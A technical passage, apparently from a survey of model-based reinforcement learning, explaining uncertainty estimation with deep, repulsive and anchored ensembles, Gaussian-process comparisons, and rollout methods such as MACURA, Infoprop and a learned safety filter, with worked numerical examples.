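Young describes another way an ensemble's disagreement can collapse, which occurs when the networks learn from many versions of a problem. In the test, a hidden coin toss set the probability of an outcome to either 0.1 or 0.9, and the data contained no evidence of which. The best single prediction is 0.5. As eight networks approached it, their disagreement, measured as information rather than variance, fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. An ordinary dynamics model trains on one dataset from one environment, so this result matters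 mainly for models trained across many environments.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles are a good way to approximate a Bayesian average, although the method began without a Bayesian justification and many researchers classed it as an alternative to Bayesian inference. The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks. Retraining from new starting weights can reach several of them, whereas many methods labelled Bayesian explore only one. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) support this explanation with experiments in *Deep Ensembles*, where random starting weights produced more varied functions than popular methods that sample around a single solution.

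An ensemble that reaches several peaks may still give them the wrong weights. Suppose the posterior gives one group of solutions a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but random initialization leads to each group equally often. The ensemble will then treat them as equally plausible. Hoang and Ngo similarly object that ensemble members always count equally and that no step corrects how much each one counts. Plain ensembles also ignore the width of each peak, which is why their members did not disagree in the one-weight model.

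D'Angelo and Fortuin conclude that standard ensembles are not guaranteed to approach the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021), however, gives assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) puts both kinds of method into one mathematical framework and proves convergence for new ensembles whose members interact during training.

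Researchers who call ensembles Bayesian do so mostly because ensembles perform well, while the main objection is that nothing guarantees they approximate Bayesian inference. This objection matters less when a planner only has to rank states by uncertainty.

### Pushing members apart

Repulsion adds a term to training that drives similar members away from each other. In the simplest version by D'Angelo and Fortuin, each update changes the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* of member *i* by a small step in the direction

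$$\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid\text{data}) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)} ,$$

where the kernel *k* is large when two members have similar weights. The first term improves the fit and respects the prior. The second moves the member away from its neighbours. With infinitely many members, this procedure converges to the posterior, but the result says little about an ensemble of five.

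Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion between the members' predictions. On a one-dimensional problem with two clusters of data, plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were overconfident in the gap between the clusters, while repulsion between predictions gave uncertainty very close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

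The results on images were less clear. The table compares a plain ensemble with one that uses a version of repulsion between its members' predictions. Each detection score is the probability that an unfamiliar image is ranked as more uncertain than a familiar one, measured by either the members' disagreement or total uncertainty (the entropy of their averaged prediction).

| Training images | Ensemble | Detection by disagreement | Detection by total uncertainty | Accuracy |
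|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Plain | 0.975 | 0.958 | 91.1% |
| Clothing | Repulsive | 0.980 | 0.971 | 91.3% |
| Animals and vehicles | Plain | 0.736 | 0.843 | 85.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | Repulsive | 0.758 | 0.791 | 84.9% |

Repulsion improved detection based on disagreement between members on both datasets. On the harder dataset, it also reduced accuracy and made total uncertainty less useful. The plain ensemble's total uncertainty was still the best detector there. One possible weakness is that the method compares predictions on batches of training data, where the members ought to agree. For a dynamics model, the method could instead compare predictions on imagined states far from the data, but these experiments did not test that.

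Other methods seek diversity without training several full networks. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) applies repulsion to an ensemble of last layers, so the members can share the rest of the network. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which weights each should keep. Together they recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble, but they detected unfamiliar images less well than the wide network did using its predictive entropy.

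## Anchored ensembles

A weight penalty limits overfitting, but pulling every network's weights towards zero makes the ensemble members too similar. In 2018, Pearce and colleagues proposed anchoring, which keeps the penalty but pulls each network's weights towards its own anchor instead. Each anchor is drawn once from the prior over weights and stays fixed during training.

### The loss

Let θ<sub>*j*,*i*</sub> be weight *i* of network *j* and *a*<sub>*j*,*i*</sub> the matching entry of its anchor. Pearce and colleagues train network *j* to minimise

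$$L_j = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n-\mu_j(x_n)\big)^2 + \frac1N\sum_i \Gamma_i\,(\theta_{j,i}-a_{j,i})^2, \qquad \Gamma_i=\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\tau_i^2},$$

where σ<sub>*n*</sub>² is the variance of the noise in the observed changes and τ<sub>*i*</sub>² is the prior variance of weight *i*. The numbers Γ<sub>*i*</sub> form the diagonal of a penalty matrix.

The ratio comes from Bayes' rule. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior centred on the anchor, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant, the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ<sub>*n*</sub>², plus the squared distances from the anchor divided by 2τ<sub>*i*</sub>². Multiplying this by 2σ<sub>*n*</sub>²/*N* gives the loss above. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1, Γ is 0.01. The pull towards the anchor increases with the noise variance and decreases with the prior variance.

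Squared error gives no estimate of the noise, so the engineer has to supply one. Pearce and colleagues chose the noise and prior variances by fitting a Gaussian process (GP) to the training data and checking its predictions on held-out data. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a noise variance and a prior variance for each weight.
2. Draw an anchor from the prior for each network and store it.
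3. Draw separate starting weights for each network.
4. Train each network on all the data, with the penalty centred on its own anchor.
5. Use the variance of the networks' predictions as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and add the assumed noise variance.

In the 2018 version, the starting weights were also the anchors. Pearce and colleagues later found that drawing the two separately worked better. Osband and colleagues suggest a possible reason in their work on a related method. Starting weights also affect how well gradient descent trains a network, so weights that are good for training need not be a sensible draw from the prior.

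The noise level need not be constant, because the Bayesian derivation allows other likelihoods. An engineer could replace the squared error with a Gaussian likelihood whose variance is learned. The penalty on each weight would then be (θ − *a*)²/(2*N*τ²), which doesn't require an assumed noise level, but learning the variance would introduce other problems.

In the earlier two-motor example, the second motor was off in every stored transition, so the data don't affect that motor's weight. With anchoring, each network's weight therefore settles at its anchor, and the variance across networks equals the prior variance instead of depending on the starting weights or shrinking to zero. This is the exact posterior variance, but whether it is sensible depends on the prior.

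### Why it approximates Bayesian inference

For a fixed anchor, minimising the loss gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable set of weights given the data and a prior centred on that anchor. Randomised MAP sampling repeats the calculation with random changes to the prior's centre, the data or both, and treats the solutions as draws from the posterior. In the anchored version, as *SAE* (2022) summarises it, the solutions approximately follow the posterior if the anchors are drawn from the prior.

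A model with one weight *w* shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the likelihood peaks at *w* = *m* with variance 1. The likelihood variance measures how loosely the data determine the weight. The posterior then has mean *m*/2 and variance 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

A network with anchor *a* minimises (*w* − *m*)² + (*w* − *a*)², so it ends at *w* = (*m* + *a*)/2. Averaging over many anchors gives the correct mean, *m*/2. The variance of *w* is a quarter of the anchors' variance. Anchors drawn from the prior, which has a variance of 1, therefore give 0.25, half the correct value of 0.5. Drawing the anchors with a variance of 2 corrects this.

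In general, let the prior variance be τ² and the likelihood variance λ², so that the posterior variance is *v* = 1/(1/τ² + 1/λ²). The solution is *w* = *v*(*m*/λ² + *a*/τ²), which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\frac{v^2}{\tau^4}\operatorname{Var}(a), \qquad \text{correct if}\quad \operatorname{Var}(a)=\tau^2+\frac{\tau^4}{\lambda^2}.$$

The correct anchor variance depends on λ², which the engineer doesn't know before training. In a network, λ² becomes a covariance matrix over thousands of weights. In 2018, Pearce and colleagues suggested tuning the anchor variance by cross-validation. In their 2020 paper, they instead draw anchors from the prior and work out the resulting bias. If the prior and likelihood are Gaussian in the weights, the ensemble's mean is correct but its variance is generally too small. In their example with three weights, the true posterior variances are 0.95, 0.59 and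 0.64, and anchoring gives 0.49, 0.22 and 0.22.

With anchors from the prior, the formula gives the correct variance multiplied by *v*/τ², the fraction of the prior variance that remains after seeing the data. The ensemble therefore underestimates the variance by a larger factor where there are more data. For *N* observations at *x* = 1, with noise and prior variances of 1, the exact posterior variance is 1/(*N* + 1), but the anchored ensemble's is 1/(*N* + 1)². After five observations the values are 0.167 and 0.028, so the ensemble's variance is six times too small. After 100 observations it is 101 times too small. The ensemble's variance still shrinks as data accumulate, and it isn't zero, as it would be for a plain ensemble trained on the full dataset.

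Underestimating the noise makes this worse. If the engineer assumes a noise variance of 0.01 when it is really 1, the disagreement after five observations falls from 0.028 to about 0.000004. This mistake doesn't affect the unused motor's weight, provided training runs long enough for the weight to reach its anchor.

### Two cases where the variance is exact

Anchoring gives the correct variance for a weight that the data do not constrain. The likelihood variance is then infinite, so the posterior variance equals the prior variance and *v*/τ² is 1. Pearce and colleagues call such weights extrapolation parameters, and their proof does not require a Gaussian likelihood. Examples include the unused motor's weight and the weights attached to corner pixels that are blank in every training image. These weights can change predictions only for new kinds of input. An anchored ensemble can therefore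 stay uncertain far from its data even though its members disagree too little near the data.

The variance is also correct for some perfectly correlated weights. Suppose both motors always receive the same command and the data are noiseless. The data then fix the sum of the two weights, *s*, but not their difference. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, its exact posterior variance is 0.5. An anchored network ends at the point nearest its anchor where the weights add up to *s*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> = (*s* + *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>)/2. Its variance across the ensemble is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which matches the exact value. A shared penalty would set both weights to *s*/2 in every network, even though one motor might be responsible for the whole effect.

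The general theorem applies to weights rescaled so that each has a prior variance of 1. The anchored posterior then equals the true one if every eigenvalue of the rescaled posterior covariance matrix is 0 or 1. The eigenvalues are the variances of independent combinations of weights, such as the sum and difference of the two motors' weights. For each combination, anchoring turns a variance of *v* into *v*², and these are equal only when *v* is 0 or 1. Anchoring is therefore exact when the data determine each combination either completely or not at all. A linear model approaches this condition as the noise approaches zero, so the method's variance should be more accurate in a deterministic simulator than on a noisy robot.

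Pearce and colleagues argue that neural networks partly meet these conditions. If two ReLU units switch on in the same gap between data points, their outgoing weights can be perfectly correlated. In a small example of this kind, the true variances were 0.169 and 0.338, and anchoring gave 0.166 and 0.338. Wider networks probably contain more such pairs, which may explain why anchoring works better in practice than the general result suggests, but this is a conjecture. The Gaussian assumption is only approximate, because a network's posterior has many peaks.

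A test on image classifiers is consistent with the idea that anchoring helps most far from the training data. Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on eight kinds of clothing and counted how often they gave an answer at least 90 per cent confidence. On images of random noise, the ensembles did so 0.6 per cent of the time with anchoring, 4.5 per cent with no penalty and 14.3 per cent with a shared penalty. On two kinds of clothing left out of training, which look more like the training images, anchoring had no advantage over the shared penalty (45.2 per cent with anchoring, 42.9 per cent with the shared penalty).

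### Randomised prior functions

Osband and colleagues developed a method closely related to anchoring that also corrects the missing variance in linear models. Each network trains on its own copy of the data, with random noise added once to each target. In the one-weight example, this gives *m* a variance of 1 across networks. The variance of (*m* + *a*)/2 is then (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the exact posterior variance. Osband and colleagues prove that combining anchors drawn from the prior with noisy targets gives exact posterior draws for any linear model with Gaussian noise. The engineer still has to know the noise variance, but not the likelihood variance of the weights.

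They also propose expressing the prior through a network's predictions instead of through a penalty on its distance from an anchor. Each member of the ensemble predicts the sum

$$\mu_j(x)=f_j(x)+p_j(x),$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is a random network that never changes, called a prior function, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is a network that training adjusts until the sum fits the data. Near the data, *f<sub>j</sub>* learns to compensate for *p<sub>j</sub>*, so the members agree. Far from the data, nothing makes it compensate, and the different prior functions keep the members apart. In a linear model, this is equivalent to anchoring, because a weight can be written as its anchor plus a correction and the penalty falls on the correction. In a deep network, the two methods can behave differently.

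Osband and colleagues compared prior functions with penalising the distance from the starting weights, on a task designed to make exploration difficult. The agent moves down an *N*-by-*N* grid and chooses left or right at each step. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Random exploration takes on the order of 2<sup>*N*</sup> episodes to find the reward, which is about a million when *N* is 20. The agents used ensembles of 20 small networks to estimate the value of each action. With prior functions, learning time grew roughly as *N*³. Penalising the distance from the starting weights gave little or no benefit over having no prior.

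They suggest that a penalty on a large network's many weights may have little control over its output, whereas a prior function acts on the output directly. But the networks in this test estimated the value of actions, not the dynamics. They were also anchored to their starting weights, the arrangement Pearce and colleagues later abandoned. The result is a good reason to try prior functions in a dynamics model, but it doesn't show that they would work better there than separately drawn anchors.

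### Checking against a Gaussian process

Researchers can test how close an anchored ensemble comes to the posterior by using very wide networks, because the posterior can be calculated exactly in the limit of infinite width. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights are independent random draws with suitably scaled variances, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the number of units grows. The outputs at any set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the infinitely wide network is a GP. Its kernel depends on the activation function and the prior variances, and the standard GP formulas give its posterior.

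Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles of ReLU networks with the corresponding GP. They trained both on half of a dataset of Boston house prices and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions on the other half. They varied the width of the networks from 4 to 1,024 units and the number of networks from 3 to 40. The divergence fell as either number grew, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units. The variance shortfall in the general theorem could explain this remaining difference, though imperfect training could contribute too.

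#### What later theory adds

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, studied very wide networks trained with a penalty on the distance from their starting weights. Training such a network barely changes any individual weight, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. Two kernels describe it. *K* is the covariance of the untrained networks' outputs, and the neural tangent kernel, Θ, measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another.

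They prove that the average of the trained networks equals the posterior mean of a GP with kernel Θ, and that the strength of the penalty, β, acts as the noise variance. The variance across networks, however, mixes the two kernels and does not generally match the posterior variance of any GP. With a single observation, their formula for the variance at that input reduces to

$$K\left(\frac{\beta}{\Theta+\beta}\right)^2, \qquad \text{whereas the GP's posterior variance is}\quad \frac{\Theta\beta}{\Theta+\beta}.$$

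If all three quantities are 1, these are 0.25 and 0.5, the same shortfall as in the one-weight example.

In real networks, *K* is also smaller than Θ, so the untrained outputs have less variance than a GP with kernel Θ would. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) supplies the missing variance by adding a specially constructed random function to each network. With noisy targets and a suitably weighted penalty as well, the trained networks become exact posterior draws in the infinite-width limit. The paper also proves that the modified ensemble makes more conservative predictions than a standard one in that limit.

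Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, extend this kind of analysis to random network distillation, which takes less compute. This method trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the training inputs, and uses its error on a new input to measure how unfamiliar that input is. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected error matches the variance of a plain ensemble up to a constant factor. With a specially designed random network as the target, the errors instead match the spread of an exact posterior. These results do not establish how closely networks of ordinary width follow them.

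### Results on regression data

Pearce and colleagues also tested anchored ensembles on ten standard regression datasets, using five networks with one hidden layer each. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on held-out data (lower is better). The figures for the probabilistic ensemble come from the paper that popularised that method. The single network has an ordinary weight penalty and one constant predictive variance.

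| Dataset | Assumed noise variance | Probabilistic ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Exact GP | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Naval | 10<sup>−7</sup> | −5.63 | −7.17 | −10.05 | −6.58 |
| Yacht | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Kin8nm | 0.02 | −1.20 | −1.09 | −1.22 | −1.17 |
| Power | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.80 | 2.86 |
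| Concrete | 0.05 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Boston | 0.08 | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.70 |
| Protein | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Song | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.59 |

Anchoring clearly beat the probabilistic ensemble on the three datasets with almost no noise. Pearce and colleagues suggest that uncertainty between data points matters more when noise is low, and that anchoring captures it well. The low noise also brings the data closer to the conditions under which anchoring is exact.

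The probabilistic ensemble did better on Protein and Song, two of the noisiest datasets, probably because of its learned variance. On Song, it scored 3.35, while the three methods with constant noise scored between 3.59 and 3.62. One of those three was the GP, which trained on only 20,000 of the 515,345 examples. Several of the other differences are too small to interpret. On Boston, for example, the gap is 0.11 and the probabilistic ensemble's standard error is 0.25.

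Kin8nm fits the pattern less well, because anchoring lost there despite fairly low noise. The small size of the networks may explain this, since five anchored networks with two hidden layers reached −1.25. Using ten networks instead of five also improved the score, from 0.96 to 0.52 on Energy and from 0.37 to 0.18 on Yacht.

The single network's result casts doubt on the whole benchmark. It predicts the same variance for every input, so it cannot identify which predictions are uncertain, yet it beat both five-network anchoring and the probabilistic ensemble on the Energy dataset. Pearce and colleagues themselves question whether these datasets are a valid test of uncertainty. As in the early dropout tests, the held-out points come from random splits, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods perform on unfamiliar states.

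### Recent uses

Some recent papers apply anchoring outside reinforcement learning. *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon* (2026) uses it in particle physics because ordinary weight penalties make the uncertainty too small where there are no measurements. Each network has its own frozen anchor, as in the original method. *An uncertainty-aware physics-informed neural network solution for the Black-Scholes equation* (2025) uses an anchored loss for option pricing, but allows the anchor to come from a first round of training on the data. Such an anchor may stabilise training, but it is not a draw from the prior, so the Bayesian argument above does not apply.

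Arcieri and colleagues chose anchored ensembles for their comparison of dynamics models because they expected the method to give well-calibrated uncertainty, but its returns were weak. Pearce and colleagues had seen more promising results on a noisy cart-pole task, where an anchored ensemble of dynamics models handled increasing noise best.

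## Carrying uncertainty through a multi-step plan

Dropout, ensembles and Gaussian processes estimate the uncertainty of a single prediction. A planner may predict 20 steps ahead, using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction, so errors carry over. The planner's final uncertainty depends on both the model and how the algorithm links one step to the next.

### Means, moments and particles

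Mean propagation tracks a single predicted state. At each step, the algorithm averages the ensemble members' predictions and uses the average as the input to the next step. This takes little compute, but Chua and colleagues point out that small biases can compound quickly and that the planner has no measure of how accurate the final estimate is.

Moment matching follows a Gaussian instead of a single state. Let μ(*s*) be the predicted next state and σ²(*s*) its total variance, including disagreement. The next mean and variance are

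$$m_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}[\mu(s_t)], \qquad v_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(s_t)]+\operatorname{Var}[\mu(s_t)],$$

where the averages run over the current Gaussian. The algorithm keeps these two numbers, forgets the rest of the distribution and repeats. PILCO works this way. A single Gaussian cannot represent two separate outcomes, though that may sometimes help. Chua and colleagues relay a hypothesis from the Deep PILCO paper that moment matching smooths the planner's objective and discourages plans with several possible outcomes.

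Particle methods track many simulated states at once. In Chua and colleagues' version, trajectory sampling, 20 particles start at the current state. At each step, one of five ensemble members predicts a Gaussian over each particle's next state, and the algorithm samples the next state from that Gaussian. The algorithm can choose a new member at random at every step or keep the same member for a particle's whole rollout. It scores the plan by averaging the reward over the particles.

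### Ten steps with two members

Suppose an ensemble has two members and the state starts at 1. One member predicts that each step multiplies the state by 0.9, the other by 1.1, and neither predicts any noise. The goal is a final state between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Method | State after ten steps | Standard deviation | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Moment matching | Gaussian with mean 1 | 0.32 | 88% |
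| Particles, member redrawn | 0.35 to 2.59, with mean 1 | 0.32 | 93% |
| Particles, member kept | 0.35 or 2.59 | 1.12 | 0% |

If either member is right, the plan will fail. Only the method that keeps the member predicts this.

The environment follows the same law at every step. If the true factor is 1.1, it stays 1.1, so the errors all have the same sign and grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Redrawing the member at each step makes the errors independent, as if the law changed at random. Many of them then cancel, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Both methods give a standard deviation of 0.1 after one step. After ten, it is 1.12 when one member is kept throughout and 0.32 when the member is redrawn. Redrawing can produce 1,024 sequences of members, and only two of them use the same member throughout. Moment matching also gives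 0.32, because fitting a Gaussian discards which member produced which state.

Redrawing also makes the environment look more random than it is. The example has no randomness, yet the redrawn rollouts scatter, so the 0.32 overstates the noise as well as understating the ignorance. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with an ensemble trained on a one-dimensional random walk, where the redrawn rollouts spread much more widely over 100 steps than the real ones.

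Most recent methods redraw the ensemble member at each step anyway. This can help because a real ensemble rarely contains one member that is right everywhere, and switching between members can average out their mistakes. Chua and colleagues also found that the choice of propagation method affected returns much less than the choice of model.

### Separating noise from ignorance

Keeping the same ensemble member for each particle throughout the plan also lets the planner separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The variance among particles that share a member, averaged over all members, estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of each member's particle mean across the ensemble estimates the epistemic part.

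Suppose each step in the example also adds noise with a variance of 0.01. After ten steps, the aleatoric variance is 0.05 for the first member and 0.27 for the second, or 0.16 on average. The epistemic variance is still 1.26, so the planner can attribute most of its uncertainty to not knowing the law. If particles redraw their member at every step, the total variance is 0.21, and the planner can't separate it into aleatoric and epistemic parts because the particles are no longer grouped by member.

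The split is imprecise when there are few particles. With 20 particles and five members, each member's average is taken over only four particles, so it is noisy. This noise adds about a fifth of the aleatoric variance to the epistemic estimate. In the example that is 0.03, which hardly matters next to 1.26, but in a familiar state it could be much larger than the epistemic part.

### Fixed masks and sampled functions

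With MC dropout, drawing one mask per particle and holding it for the whole rollout is equivalent to keeping the same ensemble member. Deep PILCO does this, but it also resamples its particles at every step, so a particle's new state no longer reflects its own mask's earlier predictions. In the two-member example, this resampling would bring the standard deviation back down to 0.32.

With a Gaussian process, the planner can sample one function from the posterior and follow it. It only needs the function's values at the inputs the rollout visits:

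1. Draw the change at the first input from the posterior.
2. Add that value to the data as a noiseless observation.
3. Move the particle, adding environmental noise separately.
4. Draw the next change from the updated posterior, and repeat.

If the rollout returns to an earlier input, it gets the same change again. If the posterior variance at that input is 0.64, the sum of the two changes has a variance of 2.56, whereas independent draws would give 1.28. To repeat the change, each particle needs its own growing set of observations. PILCO's moment matching doesn't need these sets because it applies the posterior afresh at each step, which amounts to redrawing the change.

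### What a controller does with the number

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three responses to an uncertain model: plan conservatively, shorten the rollouts, or collect more real data. The table shows which kind of uncertainty each response is based on.

| Rule | Uncertainty it needs | If noise counts as epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Seek uncertain actions | Epistemic | The agent keeps returning to noisy states where it learns nothing |
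| Penalise uncertain actions | Epistemic, if the aim is to avoid model errors | The agent avoids good but noisy actions, however much data it has |
| Stop uncertain rollouts | Epistemic | Rollouts end early in noisy regions, so the policy gets little practice there |
| Block unsafe actions | Both for predicting failure, epistemic for deciding whether to trust the prediction | The filter blocks noisy actions that the model already predicts well |
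| Compute expected value | Both together | No harm over a single step |

An exploration bonus adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted reward. Suppose gravel has a noise variance of 0.36 and a disagreement of 0.004, while ice has a noise variance of 0.02 and a disagreement of 0.34. A bonus based on total variance is slightly larger for gravel, at 0.364 against 0.36. A bonus based on disagreement is 85 times larger for ice, and it shrinks as the agent gains experience on ice.

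A penalty does the reverse. The planner replaces the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where *u* is the uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has 8 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the scores are 7 and 7.5, so the agent gives up some predicted reward for a more reliable prediction.

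Yu, Thomas and colleagues used this rule in MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization, 2020). MOPO learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test a doubtful prediction, so avoiding uncertain actions makes sense. But its penalty comes from the learned standard deviations, so it can also penalize ordinary noise. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) warns that a penalty can make it harder for an agent that is still collecting data to expand the region it knows.

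### Stopping where the members disagree: MACURA

The 2024 paper introduces MACURA (Model-Based Actor-Critic with Uncertainty-Aware Rollout Adaption), which builds on MBPO. Both methods start short imagined rollouts from real states and train a policy on the results. MBPO sets the rollout length by a schedule, whereas MACURA ends each rollout when the model becomes uncertain.

A bound on the return motivates the rule. Let *r*<sub>max</sub> be the largest possible reward, and let Δ be the largest gap between the model's and the environment's probabilities, like δ in the safe-horizon formula but only within the trusted region. If a rollout stays in that region for *T* steps, the real return falls short of the predicted one by at most

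$$C = 2r_{\max}\,\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(t+1).$$

With Δ = 0.01 and γ close to 1, *C* is 1.1*r*<sub>max</sub> after ten steps, while the largest possible return is 10*r*<sub>max</sub>. After 100 steps *C* is 101*r*<sub>max</sub>, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100*r*<sub>max</sub>, so the bound is useless. Using the model only in regions where it is accurate keeps Δ small, but even small errors limit the length of a rollout.

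MACURA cannot measure Δ, so it uses disagreement in its place. It compares every pair of members with a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two Gaussians are, and averages the results. In one dimension, if all members have the same learned variance σ², the measure reduces to

$$u=\frac{s^2}{4\sigma^2},$$

where *s*² is the sample variance of the members' means. For the familiar and unfamiliar states in the first worked example of disagreement, *u* is 0.06 and 5.3. Noise alone does not raise this measure. But because σ² is in the denominator, a learned variance that grows very large in an unfamiliar state can hide real disagreement.

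Each round of rollouts then works as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred real states from the stored data.
2. Predict one step from each and compute *u*.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these values, average it with those of earlier rounds, and multiply by a scaling factor ξ. The result is the threshold.
4. Continue each rollout, redrawing the member at every step, while *u* stays below the threshold. Otherwise discard the last transition and stop.
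5. Stop after ten steps in any case.

The model has already seen the starting states, so its disagreement there gives a reference for what counts as certain.

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested MACURA on five simulated robots, with five seeds each. It learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, especially on the humanoid and the four-legged "ant". Its final returns often exceeded those of Soft Actor-Critic, the model-free algorithm MACURA uses to train its policy. MACURA also outperformed MBPO at all three levels of random noise added to a simulated running robot's actions.

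The main comparison overstates the benefit of the stopping rule, because MACURA explored with random noise correlated over time while MBPO acted deterministically. With the same exploration noise and a finely tuned schedule, MBPO could compete with MACURA in some environments. MACURA is easier to tune because only ξ changes between tasks, but ξ ranged from 0.3 to 30.

On the humanoid, a high ξ destabilised learning because the policy exploited model errors, but a low ξ was too cautious and also destabilised it. The researchers suspect that a strict threshold leaves the policy with too narrow a range of data, so its value estimates overfit.

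### Removing the false noise: Infoprop

MACURA still redraws members, so its rollouts contain the false noise from the ten-step example. Infoprop, from the 2025 paper, is designed to remove this noise. For one state variable, Infoprop first combines the members' Gaussians into a single estimate of the environment. The combined noise variance *a* is the harmonic mean of the learned variances, and the combined mean μ̄ gives more weight to members with less noise. The disagreement *e* is the average squared distance of the members' means from μ̄.

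Infoprop then draws a state ŝ from a random member and treats it as a noisy reading of the true next state. A Kalman update, the standard way to correct an estimate with a noisy reading, gives a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean}=\bar\mu+\frac{a}{a+e}(\hat s-\bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance}=\frac{ae}{a+e}.$$

The rollout samples its next state from this Gaussian. Over many samples, these states have mean μ̄ and variance *a*, so the disagreement no longer adds to their spread.

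The variance in the formula measures the remaining uncertainty about the true state after the reading. With *a* = 0.02, it is 0.003 for the familiar state (*e* = 0.004) and 0.019 for the unfamiliar one (*e* = 0.34). Infoprop converts this variance to entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the unfamiliar state loses 1.25 bits more than the familiar one. A rollout stops if one step loses more than the 99th percentile of the losses on real data, or if the accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the first percentile. The second rule detects small errors that add up.

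Infoprop assumes that, where it treats the model as reliable, the combined mean is unbiased and the learned noise is not too small. It can fail when these assumptions don't hold. In the noiseless ten-step example, it would follow the average and stay at 1, a state that is impossible under either law. The remaining variance can never exceed *a*, so if the learned noise falls to near zero in an unfamiliar state, the loss stays small however much the members disagree, and the rollout continues.

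In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and still resembled real data. MBPO's schedule allowed 11 steps, and MACURA's limit was ten. When Frauenknecht and colleagues let all three run for up to 100 steps, MBPO's predictions scattered widely and MACURA's became inconsistent later in the rollouts. An agent trained with Infoprop matched or beat MACURA's returns on four simulated robots and clearly beat MBPO's.

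On the humanoid, however, its performance became unstable late in training, even though the imagined data still matched the real data. In a further test on the hopper, the strictest threshold gave the most accurate data but unstable returns, so more accurate rollouts do not guarantee a better policy. Normalising the activations in the policy and value networks stabilised them, which suggests that the policy's training also caused the instability on the humanoid.

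### Staying safe while learning

Dyna-SAuR, from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), trains a safety filter on Infoprop's rollouts. The method starts with a definition of failure, such as a robot falling over, and some initial data. The filter divides the possible actions in each state into allowed and forbidden ones, and replaces any forbidden action the policy proposes with the nearest allowed one.

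The filter learns only from rollouts simulated by the model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. A rollout that fails or enters an uncertain region ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A small extra penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary. The agent then collects real data with the filter on and refits the model. As the region where the model is certain grows, the next filter can allow more.

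The paper reports at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-legged walker. On the cart task, each of ten runs had at most one failure. These counts exclude the initial data. The filter lowered returns on both tasks compared with Infoprop without it. On the walker, returns stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method has difficulty expanding the certain region when the state has many variables. The filter also doesn't rigorously guarantee safety, because it relies on the model being accurate where the ensemble members agree.

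Even well-calibrated uncertainty may not lead to safe plans. In a simulated navigation task, *Learning from World Feedback* found that an ensemble's plans ended in a collision in 36 to 40 per cent of episodes, depending on the seed. Another model's plans did so in only 16 to 20 per cent, although its predictions ten steps ahead were less accurate. Both models passed a calibration test.

### Averaging without samples: moment closure

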